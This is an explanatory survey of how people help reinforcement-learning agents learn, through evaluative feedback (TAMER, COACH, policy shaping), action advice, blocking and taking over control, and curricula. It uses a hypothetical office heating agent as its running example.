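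| Form of help | What the person must know | Effort | What the algorithm does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback ("good" or "bad" after an action) | Whether the behaviour was good | One key press per comment, but steady watching | Treats it as reward, learns to predict it, adjusts the policy with it, or counts it as evidence |
| Action advice (naming the action to take now) | The right action, in time to use it | One answer per question if the agent asks, steady watching if it doesn't | Carries out the action and learns from the result |
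| Taking over control | How to do the task through the available controls | Full attention and practised hands | Stores the person's actions as experience to learn from |

Feedback requires the least skill from the teacher. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that some robots have too many moving parts for a simple remote control, and even a simulated helicopter needs an expert pilot. People who could not control either machine can still judge how well it is doing.

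Feedback also gives the agent the least information. If the hypothetical heating agent has three settings, one "bad" leaves two candidates. If it controls ten radiator valves with 59,049 combinations, one "bad" leaves 59,048, while one piece of advice is enough to identify the right combination. Taylor and colleagues likewise expect advice to be most useful when there are many actions, and feedback to be most useful when the teacher can't make fast, low-level decisions and the environment seldom gives a reward.

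### Why praise makes a poor reward

The simplest way to use feedback is to turn it into a number and treat that number as the reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an algorithm from 2011 that counted approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. The algorithm learned useful policies from consistent trainers and worse ones from inconsistent trainers.

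A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize its total reward, but people who praise an action don't usually think about what their praise adds up to. Suppose the operator of the heating agent presses "good" (+1) when it turns the heating on in a cool room, presses "bad" (−0.5) when it turns the heating off too soon, and gives no feedback while the temperature holds steady. With a discount factor of 0.99, turning the heating off too soon and then on again earns −0.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.49. Repeating this pair of steps forever gives a return of 0.49 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 24.6, while holding the temperature steady earns 0. The agent therefore learns to keep turning the heating off too soon, which the operator meant to discourage.

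In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues found such loops when they added feedback to the reward in small versions of Frogger and Pac-Man. When the feedback was rare or sometimes wrong, the Frogger agent could get stuck in an endless loop instead of crossing the road. The Pac-Man agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came close. Potential-based shaping would prevent this, but rare or inconsistent feedback doesn't have the required form.

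A trainer could avoid the loops by making sure that no cycle gives the agent a net positive reward. This means designing a reward function while watching a screen, and even the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study often designed faulty ones. Researchers therefore looked for other ways to interpret feedback.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), has no reward from the environment. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. At each time step:

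1. The agent predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. If the trainer presses a key, the program compares the feedback with the prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error.
3. If the trainer does nothing, Ĥ stays the same, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

The agent considers only the feedback for its next action, so it has no reason to repeat a loop of actions to get more praise. But the trainer has to think ahead. For example, if an operator sees the heating burning fuel in an empty building at 06:00 and presses "bad", the agent will learn not to heat the building early, and staff will be cold at 08:00.

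People also react late. In one of Knox and Stone's two test tasks, a simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to comment on a single action. Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and divided the credit from each key press among the recent actions accordingly. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. This works when the trainer can judge an action almost at once. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results for later work. Heating is such a task, since a complaint at 08:00 may concern a decision made two hours earlier.

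Knox and Stone tested TAMER with human trainers, at least a quarter of whom could not program. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, in sessions planned as about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The closest comparable learning algorithm needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, and they learned nothing in their first hundred or more. The TAMER figure comes from each person's third agent, so it leaves out the time the trainers spent learning to train.

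Another 19 people trained the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. On average, their agents did better than an ordinary learning algorithm over the first five attempts, but a well-tuned version of that algorithm then caught up. The five best trainers' agents stayed ahead of it, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

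Later versions replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network, as in *Deep TAMER* (2017). The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also describes DQN-TAMER, which trains one agent on feedback and another on the environment's reward, then acts on a weighted average of their policies.

### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever the agent takes it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on people recruited online. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares, and rated every step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

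The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, each participant saw either a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, an acceptable dog that took a detour, or a good dog that took the best path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People who had seen the bad dog gave its first step an average rating of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the acceptable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog. Ratings varied widely within each group, and the +9.8 was only just distinguishable from zero. The difference between the first group and each of the others is clearer evidence that people judge an action against what the agent usually does.

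In reinforcement learning, the advantage function measures this difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q and V are again the values of the action and the state, here under the agent's current policy. Suppose that on a cold morning the three settings have values of 1 (off), 2 (low) and 3 (high). If the agent nearly always leaves the heating off, V is about 1 and low heating has an advantage of +1, so the operator praises the agent for choosing it. Once the agent nearly always chooses high, V is about 3 and low heating has an advantage of −1, so the operator criticises the same choice.

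MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f in place of the advantage when it updates the policy's parameters θ:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction and criticism moves it the other way.

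TAMER and COACH respond differently to a trainer who gradually gives less praise. Suppose the operator rates high heating +4 at first and +1 once the agent uses it regularly. After the +1, TAMER lowers its predicted rating for high heating. If this falls below the prediction for another action, say 2, the agent abandons the right action. COACH still makes high heating slightly more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a real robot to perform five behaviours, and they report that TAMER unlearned behaviour on the robot for this reason.

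If the feedback equals the true advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant. But trainers can't see the policy, so they must estimate it from the agent's behaviour. COACH also needs a setting for the trainer's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applied COACH with deep networks, used one step of just over a second. A setting that suits one task and group of trainers may attach feedback to the wrong actions in another.

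### Policy shaping: feedback as evidence

Griffith and colleagues treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose high heating at 06:00 has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. If the operator labels correctly 80% of the time, P = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. If the operator labels correctly 60% of the time, P = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. Each extra "right" multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 at 80% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%. At 50% accuracy the factor is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many labels the operator gives.

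The formula applies to each action separately. If exactly one of the three settings is right and only high heating has labels, high heating is 16 times as likely to be right as each of the other two, so its probability is 16/18 ≈ 0.89.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own and rescales the products to add up to 1. For example, the agent might have learned from experience to give probabilities of 0.3 to off, 0.5 to low and 0.2 to high.

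| Setting | Agent alone | With an 80% trainer | With a 60% trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The same two labels outweigh the agent's experience if they come from the more accurate trainer, but if they come from the less accurate one, low heating stays slightly ahead.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping in Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid. A program gave the feedback. The scores below show the gain over the same agent without feedback, averaged over 500 runs. The paper's table swaps the settings of the second and third cases, but the correct order is clear from its text.

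| Feedback | Advise: Pac-Man | Advise: Frogger | Reward shaping: Pac-Man | Reward shaping: Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| On every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.00 |
| On one action in ten, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| On half of the actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

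Nearly random feedback barely harmed Advise, but in Pac-Man it made reward shaping perform much worse than learning without feedback. The comparison favors Advise in one way, because Advise was given the true value of C while the other methods were tuned for perfect feedback.

In practice, somebody has to estimate C, the probability that a trainer's feedback is right. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) has the agent estimate C for each trainer as it learns. With eight simulated trainers who were right between 20% and 90% of the time, estimating C worked clearly better than assuming 80%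 for everyone, since the agent can do the opposite of what a trainer says once it has estimated that the trainer is usually wrong.

### Advice budgets and who starts the exchange

In action advising, the teacher tells the agent which action to take at the current step. The teacher needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so the same person or program can advise agents that use a table or a neural network. Studies usually limit the teacher to a fixed amount of advice or apply a penalty for each piece. Taylor and colleagues note that advice is guaranteed not to change the best policy as long as it eventually stops.

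The budget makes timing important. If the operator agrees to answer 40 questions and the heating agent asks at every step, it uses up the budget in ten hours. Asking only when it is unsure can still waste questions on choices that matter little. Suppose that on a mild night it values "off" at −2.0 and "low" at −2.1. The values are too close for the agent to be sure which action is better, but if they are roughly right, choosing the worse one loses only 0.1.

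On a frosty morning, the agent might value "off" at −3 and "high" at −8 when the true values are −9 and −4. Because it is confident in its estimates, it chooses "off" without asking the teacher, and the true value of that choice is 5 lower than that of "high". A teacher who is watching can step in, but has to follow 96 decisions a day to catch the few that matter. Who should start the exchange therefore depends on whether the agent can recognise when it doesn't know enough and on how much time the teacher has. Taylor and colleagues describe systems in which either can start the exchange, and regard the best way to divide that role as an open question.

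A person's advice can also replace some of the agent's random exploration. In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025) have the agent explore on a fraction ε of its steps and let a person choose the action on a fraction φ of those. With ε = 0.2 and φ = 0.25, the person would choose about five of the heating agent's 96 daily actions. In simulations of drones defending an area, they found that advice sped up training and improved performance, but that too much or too little of it did harm. They also point out that an expert's time may cost more than the computing it saves.

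### Blocking an action

A person can also stop an action before it reaches the environment. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that contains pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the person keeps it in place and gives it a penalty at least as large as the one for falling in. The agent gets no signal that a person intervened, but it learns to avoid the step without ever falling in. Because the person changes only what the agent sends and receives, this works with any learning algorithm.

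The person needs only approximate estimates of how good each action is. Suppose their estimates are never wrong by more than β, and they block every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. Abel and colleagues prove that this never blocks the best action, and that no remaining action is more than 4β worse than the best. For example, if the operator's estimates are accurate to within 1 unit and are −4 for high heating, −5 for low and −9 for off, the operator blocks only "off".

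### Correcting robots by hand: HIL-SERL

Blocking tells the agent what not to do, while taking over also shows it how to recover. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot-training system called HIL-SERL around such corrections. Its robots learned to flip an object in a pan, whip a block out of a Jenga tower, pass objects between two arms, and assemble parts of a computer, a car dashboard, an IKEA shelf and a timing belt. Training works as follows:

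1. People collect examples of success and failure, and a program learns to recognise success from them. The robot's reward is positive when it completes the task and zero otherwise.
2. People record 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises on the real task. An operator watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions.
4. The learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from experience collected during practice, and updates its value estimates and policy.

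The robots reached near-perfect success rates on almost all the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Compared with robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, their success rates were about twice as high on average, and they finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast. The imitation-trained robots could not learn from trial and error, so this comparison shows the value of adding rewards to human data more than that of correcting robots during training. Luo and colleagues credit the corrections with making the harder tasks learnable. An earlier version of the system, SERL, used demonstrations but no corrections and handled simpler tasks.

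Corrections take the operator's full attention, so they are practical only when training is short. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 90,000 decisions in 2.5 hours, whereas the hypothetical heating agent makes ten in the same time.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several systems that use human corrections to improve large pretrained robot models, but objects that reinforcement learning still has to learn each task from beginning to end. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer correction method with HIL-SERL and two others on five tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations each. It measures how often the robot succeeds alone, how much people intervene and how efficiently the robot works. Counting interventions gives some idea of the labour required, but none of the three measures shows how tiring the work is or whether other people would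 teach equally well. The TAMER and COACH experiments provide more evidence on how ordinary people teach, though they date from 2009 and 2017.

### What the models of trainers leave out

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise algorithms for assuming that people are noisily rational and unbiased. The usual model is the Boltzmann distribution, in which a person chooses option i with probability

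P(i) = exp(bVᵢ) / Σ exp(bVⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the option's value to that person and b sets how reliably they choose the better one. With two options and b = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model used to learn rewards from comparisons. Under this model, people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, and their mistakes don't lean in any particular direction. An algorithm can therefore average the mistakes out by collecting more answers.

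Policy shaping makes a similar assumption, which can mislead the agent even when the algorithm has the operator's overall accuracy right. Suppose an operator is right in 80% of situations but always wrong in the rest, perhaps because they believe that a boiler should never run at night. If they label a wrong action "right" five times, the formula with C = 0.8 gives a probability of 1024/1025, or 99.9%, that the action is right, and more such labels raise it further.

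The dog-training result points to another problem for policy shaping. An operator may call low heating "right" four times because it improves on leaving the heating off. When the agent is ready to learn that high heating is better, four "wrong" labels will only bring low heating back to even odds.

Lindner and El-Assady want models that are personal, contextual and dynamic, because feedback depends on who gives it, where, and how the person changes over time. Estimating C for each trainer already makes the model more personal, and COACH allows for standards that rise as the agent improves. The benchmark B-Pref simulates people who make systematic mistakes, skip some comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last. Lindner and El-Assady consider it a promising step, but object that its simulated errors aren't based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. They say attempts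 to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions, with seven measures of quality. The measures include how easy the feedback is to give, how precise it is and how informative it is to the agent. This helps designers compare forms of feedback, but not predict what a particular trainer will do.

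A more realistic model also makes learning harder, as Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge. Trainers often give less feedback over time, which MacGlashan and colleagues point out could mean that the agent has improved or that the trainer is tired. TAMER and COACH ignore missing feedback, while the 2025 method that lets a person take over at any time counts it as approval. A tired trainer would therefore slow learning with the first two methods, and with the third would appear to approve of the agent's mistakes.

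Lindner and El-Assady report no experiment of their own, so their paper doesn't show how much these errors impair the agent's learning. TAMER worked for most of its 28 trainers even though its assumption about feedback was wrong. The risk is probably greater when the errors are all in the same direction and no environmental reward corrects them.

### How much rests on simulated trainers

In the policy-shaping experiments, the labels came from programs that knew the right action but sometimes gave the wrong label at random. This was a favourable test, because Advise assumes that errors are random and independent. Griffith and colleagues also changed the games' rewards slightly so that every state had only one best action, as Advise requires, and they assumed that every label was matched to the action it was meant for. Abel and colleagues also used programs in place of people.

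Simulated trainers let Griffith and colleagues run each method 500 times and vary the frequency and accuracy of the feedback separately, which would have been impossible with volunteers. Such tests can show that an algorithm fails even with a well-behaved trainer, but an algorithm that passes them may still fail with people.

Taylor and colleagues admit that some of their own studies used partly trained agents as teachers, and say it isn't clear how these agents differ from human teachers. In one study they cite, non-roboticists taught robots differently enough from roboticists to affect how well some algorithms performed. Taylor and colleagues recommend recruiting trainers with varied backgrounds, and they built HIPPO Gym, a platform that lets volunteers teach agents through a web browser.

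### Matching the help to the person and the task

| Situation | Suitable help | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer can judge the behaviour but not perform it, and results show within seconds | Feedback with TAMER or COACH | The trainer's reaction time, and whether their praise fades as the agent improves |
| The environment gives a reward, there are few actions, and the trainer is sometimes wrong | Policy shaping | The trainer's accuracy on cases with known answers, and whether the same mistakes recur |
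| An expert knows the right action but has little time | Advice when the agent asks | Whether the agent's doubts coincide with its costly mistakes |
| The operator can do the task well and training takes only hours | Taking over control | Whether the operator can stay attentive for a whole session |
| Some actions could cause serious harm | Blocking, by a program if decisions come too fast for a person | Whether the rule ever blocks the best action |
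| Results appear hours after the action | Comparing whole trajectories, or a written reward | Whether the person sees every result that matters, including cost |

A project can combine these methods. In the hypothetical office, a program could block the "off" action whenever the pipes might freeze, and the operator could answer a few questions a day about cold mornings. The staff know whether they are comfortable but not which decision made them so, so their button presses would probably be applied to the wrong action. They could compare whole days instead. Before the agent relies on the operator's answers, the team could ask the operator for advice on 20 recorded mornings whose outcomes are already known. If the operator gets 16 right, 0.8 is a reasonable first estimate of C, but the team should examine the four mistakes. If all four concern Monday mornings, the agent should not take the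 operator's advice on Mondays.

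## Ordering the tasks an agent learns from

A trainer can praise an agent only for something it has done, and on a hard task an untrained agent may do nothing right for a very long time. People can also help by choosing what the agent practises on. A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks meant to make the final task easier to learn. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Input* (Taylor, 2018) considers three ways a person without technical training can help an agent: giving demonstrations, giving feedback and defining a curriculum.

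### Why order matters

Suppose the hypothetical heating agent has to warm the building after a holiday and earns a reward only if every room is warm at 08:00. From 05:30 it makes ten choices among three settings, and only one sequence works. If it chooses at random, it finds that sequence in one attempt out of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The other attempts earn no reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. At one attempt a day, the first success would take about 162 years on average.

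Suppose a simulator starts the agent at 07:15 in a building that is already partly warm. Only three choices remain, so random play succeeds on average once in 3³ = 27 attempts. When the agent has learned those three, the designer moves the start three choices earlier. The agent already knows how to finish, so it only has to find the three new choices by chance, which again takes 27 attempts on average. With starts three, six, nine and ten choices from the goal, the agent needs an average of 27 + 27 + 27 + 3 = 84 attempts to find the first success at every stage. Learning takes more than one success per stage, so the real total is higher, but it is still far below 59,049.

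### Designing a curriculum

The designer begins by making easier versions of the final task, which is a form of environment shaping. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. One is to change a parameter in small steps, for example by lowering the outdoor temperature two degrees at a time. The other is to edit the task to make it more complex, for example by adding obstacles to a maze.

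The versions then need an order, and there may be no single obvious one. For example, it is hard to say whether a mild morning with one hour to heat the building is easier than a frosty morning with four. Liu and Chen therefore represent a curriculum as a graph, with arrows from each task to slightly harder ones. Any path along the arrows is a possible sequence.

The designer also needs a rule for moving the agent to the next task, such as success in 80% of attempts. A short test can move the agent on too soon. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a 17% chance of at least eight successes in ten attempts. If a program runs this test five times without the agent improving, the agent has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. With 50 attempts per test, the agent's chance of passing a single test is below 1%.

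Finally, the designer checks whether the skill carries over to the final task. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) lists three measures: how well the agent does when it first meets the final task, how long it takes to reach a set level, and how well it does in the end. Comparing training with and without a curriculum can mislead if it leaves out the time spent on the easier tasks. Suppose the heating agent needs 5,000 simulated mornings to learn the final task directly, but only 2,000 after a curriculum of 4,000 easier mornings. The agent learns the final task faster with the curriculum, but its total training rises from 5,000 mornings to 6,000.

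### Moving on too early or too late

If the agent moves on to the next task too early, it stops earning rewards. A heating agent that has learned only the last three choices and then starts at 05:30 must find the other seven by chance, which happens on average once in 2,187 attempts.

Moving on too late wastes training time and can teach habits that hurt performance on the final task. *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2022) describes this in a simulated task where an agent has to get over a wall. The agent can jump low walls directly, but it has to climb on a block to get over walls higher than about 6.5 units. An automatic curriculum raised the wall at fixed intervals up to a height of 8, keeping it low for the first 3 million of 5 million training steps. Every time step carried a small penalty, so the agent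 had good reason to ignore the block while the walls were low. When the walls became too high to jump, its performance collapsed and didn't recover. A few high walls early on might have prevented this by giving the agent some reason to try the block.

### People who adjust the difficulty during training

Zeng and colleagues also let people control the difficulty. At ten points during training, a user inspected the agent's progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it unchanged. Besides the wall task, the users worked on a grid with up to five obstacles and on a four-legged crawler that had to reach a moving target. The researchers compared the results with those of PPO agents trained without a curriculum.

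On the grid, agents with human-guided curricula learned to cope with all five obstacles, while agents without a curriculum failed with more than three. The guided crawler moved faster and reached the target once or twice more per episode. On the wall task, one user's agent clearly beat the agent without a curriculum, but another's learned less well and only matched it by the end. Both users' agents did much better than the one trained with the automatic curriculum.

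This is weak evidence that people are better than programs at setting difficulty. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small but don't report its size. Their automatic curriculum followed a timetable regardless of how the agent was doing, so the users' advantage may come simply from responding to the agent's progress, which a program can also do.

### Curricula designed by non-experts

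In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2018), Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to plan a whole curriculum in advance. They recruited 95 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded 15 who finished in under five minutes or submitted two curricula with only one task each. The learner was a virtual dog that had to follow written commands in a house with coloured rooms. Its final task was to "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three objects.

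The participants could choose from 16 other houses, most of them simpler, with 94 combinations of house and command. None of these combinations used the final command. After watching the dog train on their curriculum, the participants had to redesign it at least once. The researchers tested each person's first and last curricula, 160 in all, 20 times each.

Programs acted as the trainer and commented on about half of the dog's actions. One program was always right, one was wrong in 20% of its comments, and one commented only when the dog was unsure what to do. The researchers counted how many comments the dog needed before it could do the task.

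With all three trainers, the dog needed fewer comments on the final task after a participant's curriculum than without one. When the researchers included the comments on the easier tasks, they reported a lower total only for the trainer that was always right.

Peng and colleagues also generated 800 random curricula with one to four tasks each. The participants' curricula prepared the dog better for the final task than the random ones did, but required more comments in total. Length may explain part of both results, since the participants' curricula averaged 3.4 tasks and the random ones 2.5. Among the random curricula, longer ones always left the dog with less to learn in the final task.

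The choice of tasks also mattered. In 72.5% of the participants' curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, compared with 55.8% of the random curricula. The dog needed fewer comments, both on the final task and in total, with these participants' curricula than with the participants' other curricula. Participants tended to pick the simplest houses that contained one of the needed concepts, and houses that closely resembled the final one. The researchers then changed the learning algorithm so that the dog expected the most frequently taught concepts to matter in the final task, which reduced the number of comments further.

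The dog could already plan a route to any goal, so it only had to learn what the commands meant. The experiment therefore shows that non-experts can save a trainer some effort, but it doesn't show that they can lead an agent to a reward it would otherwise never find. The 2020 survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* found very little other research on how people design curricula.

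### How automatic methods choose the next task

Automatic methods use a rule to choose the next task. Suppose a program has measured the hypothetical heating agent's success rate on four kinds of morning, once last week and once this week.

| Task | Success last week | Success this week | Change | p(1 − p) this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild morning | 95% | 96% | 1 point | 0.04 |
| Cool morning | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 0.25 |
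| Frosty morning | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 0.21 |
| Restart after a holiday | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 |

A rule based on learning progress picks the frosty morning, where the agent's performance is changing fastest. A rule based on intermediate success picks the cool morning, where the success rate p is closest to 50%. Outcomes vary most from one attempt to the next at 50%, because their variance, p(1 − p), is highest there. Neither rule picks the holiday restart, so both depend on skill from frosty mornings carrying over to it until the agent sometimes succeeds.

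Learning progress is the harder of the two to measure. If the program uses 20 attempts for each measurement, a task's constant 50% success rate can easily appear to change by 16 points.

*Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the choice of tasks as its own Markov decision process. A second agent observes the learner's current policy and chooses its next task, until the learner reaches a set level of performance on the final task. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes a system in which a language model chooses the next task based on the agent's state, skills and history. The resulting curriculum beat those written by experts.

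### Active Curriculum Refinement

Liu and Chen's program, PATH, follows many paths through a graph of tasks at once. In its first phase, it works as follows:

1. It places a set of markers on the easiest tasks.
2. It picks markers at random and trains the agent on their tasks.
3. If the agent's average return on a task reaches a threshold, the marker moves to a randomly chosen harder task.
4. If the agent has practised a task a set number of times without reaching the threshold, the marker goes back to an easy task.

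Once enough paths have ended, the program starts to favour tasks with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. Nobody knows the best possible return, so PATH estimates regret by how far the agent's recent returns exceeded its predictions. A task that the agent always fails gets a low score because the returns don't exceed the predictions, even though the true regret may be large. The estimate therefore favours tasks where the agent has begun to improve. PATH also keeps adding easy tasks so that the agent can relearn anything it has forgotten.

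Liu and Chen tested PATH on mazes with up to 60 blocks and on rough terrain for a simulated two-legged walker. They compared it with three other methods, training each for 20,000 PPO updates with five seeds. The table shows the results on 1,000 random mazes and 1,000 random terrains.

| Method | How it chooses tasks | Mazes solved | Terrains solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | At random | 95.0% | 1% |
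| PLR | Repeats tasks with high scores | 97.7% | 2% |
| ACCEL | Repeats such tasks and edits them | 97.6% | 4% |
| PATH | Moves to harder tasks after mastery, then favours high regret | 99.4% | 11% |

On ten difficult mazes that people had designed, PATH solved up to 98% on average, while ACCEL and PLR solved around 80%. Most of the random terrains were too hard for every method.

PATH never left its first phase on the mazes, so the regret scores contributed nothing there. Its lead over ACCEL, which makes the same kind of edits, probably comes from waiting until the agent has mastered a maze before making it harder. On the terrains, PATH switched after about 8,000 updates. Agents that stayed in the first phase learned quickly and then levelled off, while agents that used regret from the start learned more slowly but kept improving. Regret-based updates also took nearly twice as long to run,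 so comparing the methods by updates rather than hours somewhat overstates PATH's advantage on the terrains.

### Choosing problems for language models

A problem is useful for training a language model only if some of the model's answers to it are right and others are wrong. With eight answers per problem, the chance of such a mixture is 99% at a success rate of 50%, but only 34% at a success rate of 5%. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mathematically derives the same preference for success rates near 50%.

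Measuring success rates is slow because generating answers takes up most of the training time. *SPEED-RL* (2025) therefore generates four to eight answers to each problem first, and generates the rest only for promising problems. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate, before the model answers, how much the rewards will vary. The exact range of success rates used to select problems may not matter much. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept problems with success rates between 20% and 50%. Removing this filter lowered the score on a test of hard prompts by 6.8 percentage points, while moderate changes to the range had much less effect.

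Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, asked whether a model should keep training on problems of medium difficulty or move on to harder ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and sorted them into five overlapping bands by how many of eight answers were right. In the staged curriculum, the model moved to the next band when two further tests, 50 updates apart, showed no improvement larger than the test's noise. The table gives the average accuracy of three runs.

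| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% |
| Always medium (3 to 5 of 8 right) | 64.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard (2 to 4 of 8 right) | 65.9% |
| Staged, continued with harder problems (1 to 3 of 8 right) | 64.1% |

The staged curriculum beat the fixed order in all three runs, but only by 3, 5 and 19 of the test's 1,319 problems. The comparison was strict on the staged curriculum in one respect, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score at any point in training for the first three rows but chose the staged model without looking at the test.

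They attribute the drop in the last row to problems that were too hard, but longer training may also have contributed. In two of the three runs, another 100 updates in the moderately hard band also sharply lowered accuracy on the problems used to monitor that band. One of the runs on medium problems lost more than two points on the test within 50 updates, without changing bands.

Difficulty estimates also go out of date. In a separate run without selection, Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 problems. Of the 270 that started at medium difficulty, only 56 were still medium at the end, even though the overall ranking from easy to hard had changed little.

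### When order makes no difference

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no reliable benefit from ordering problems by difficulty. They trained several models with up to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems and tested them on harder problems of the same types. They compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each. On arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, for example, the score of a model with 1 billion parameters rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order.

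This is consistent with the calculation for the heating agent, because random order still gave the models easy problems from the beginning. They could already solve some of these, so they didn't have to wait for a first reward. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* cites a similar result, in which adding easy tasks to the training mix helped about as much as a curriculum. The agent spent little time on the easy tasks because it finished them quickly. Mordig and colleagues also measured final performance, and note that a curriculum might still speed up learning.

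The best schedule may also depend on the type of problem. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a curriculum worked best for Sudoku, a mixed schedule for arithmetic, and random order for programming. A team that already has a wide range of problems should therefore compare any curriculum with random sampling before adopting it.

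### What people still set

In all these automatic methods, people decide which tasks exist, what counts as harder and what the agent should finally be able to do.

| Method | Range of tasks | Measure of difficulty | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chen's maze experiment | Mazes of 15 × 15 squares with up to 60 blocks | Number of blocks | Ten handmade mazes and 1,000 random ones |
| Li and colleagues' staged curriculum | GSM8K training problems | Right answers out of eight | GSM8K test problems |
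| *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* | A fixed list of tasks | None set directly, as the second agent learns which task to choose | A set level on one task |

The choice of difficulty measure can affect the trained model even when two measures largely agree. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) built one curriculum from the number of reasoning steps each problem needs and another from a model's success rates. Problems with more steps had lower success rates, yet the curriculum based on success rates produced a markedly worse model.

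If the coldest simulated morning is −5 degrees, no selection rule will prepare the hypothetical heating agent for −15. If the program measures difficulty only by outdoor temperature, it will rate a mild Monday after a long holiday as easy, although the building has been cooling for ten days. If the final target is the average success rate over a whole winter, training can stop while the agent still fails on the few coldest mornings.

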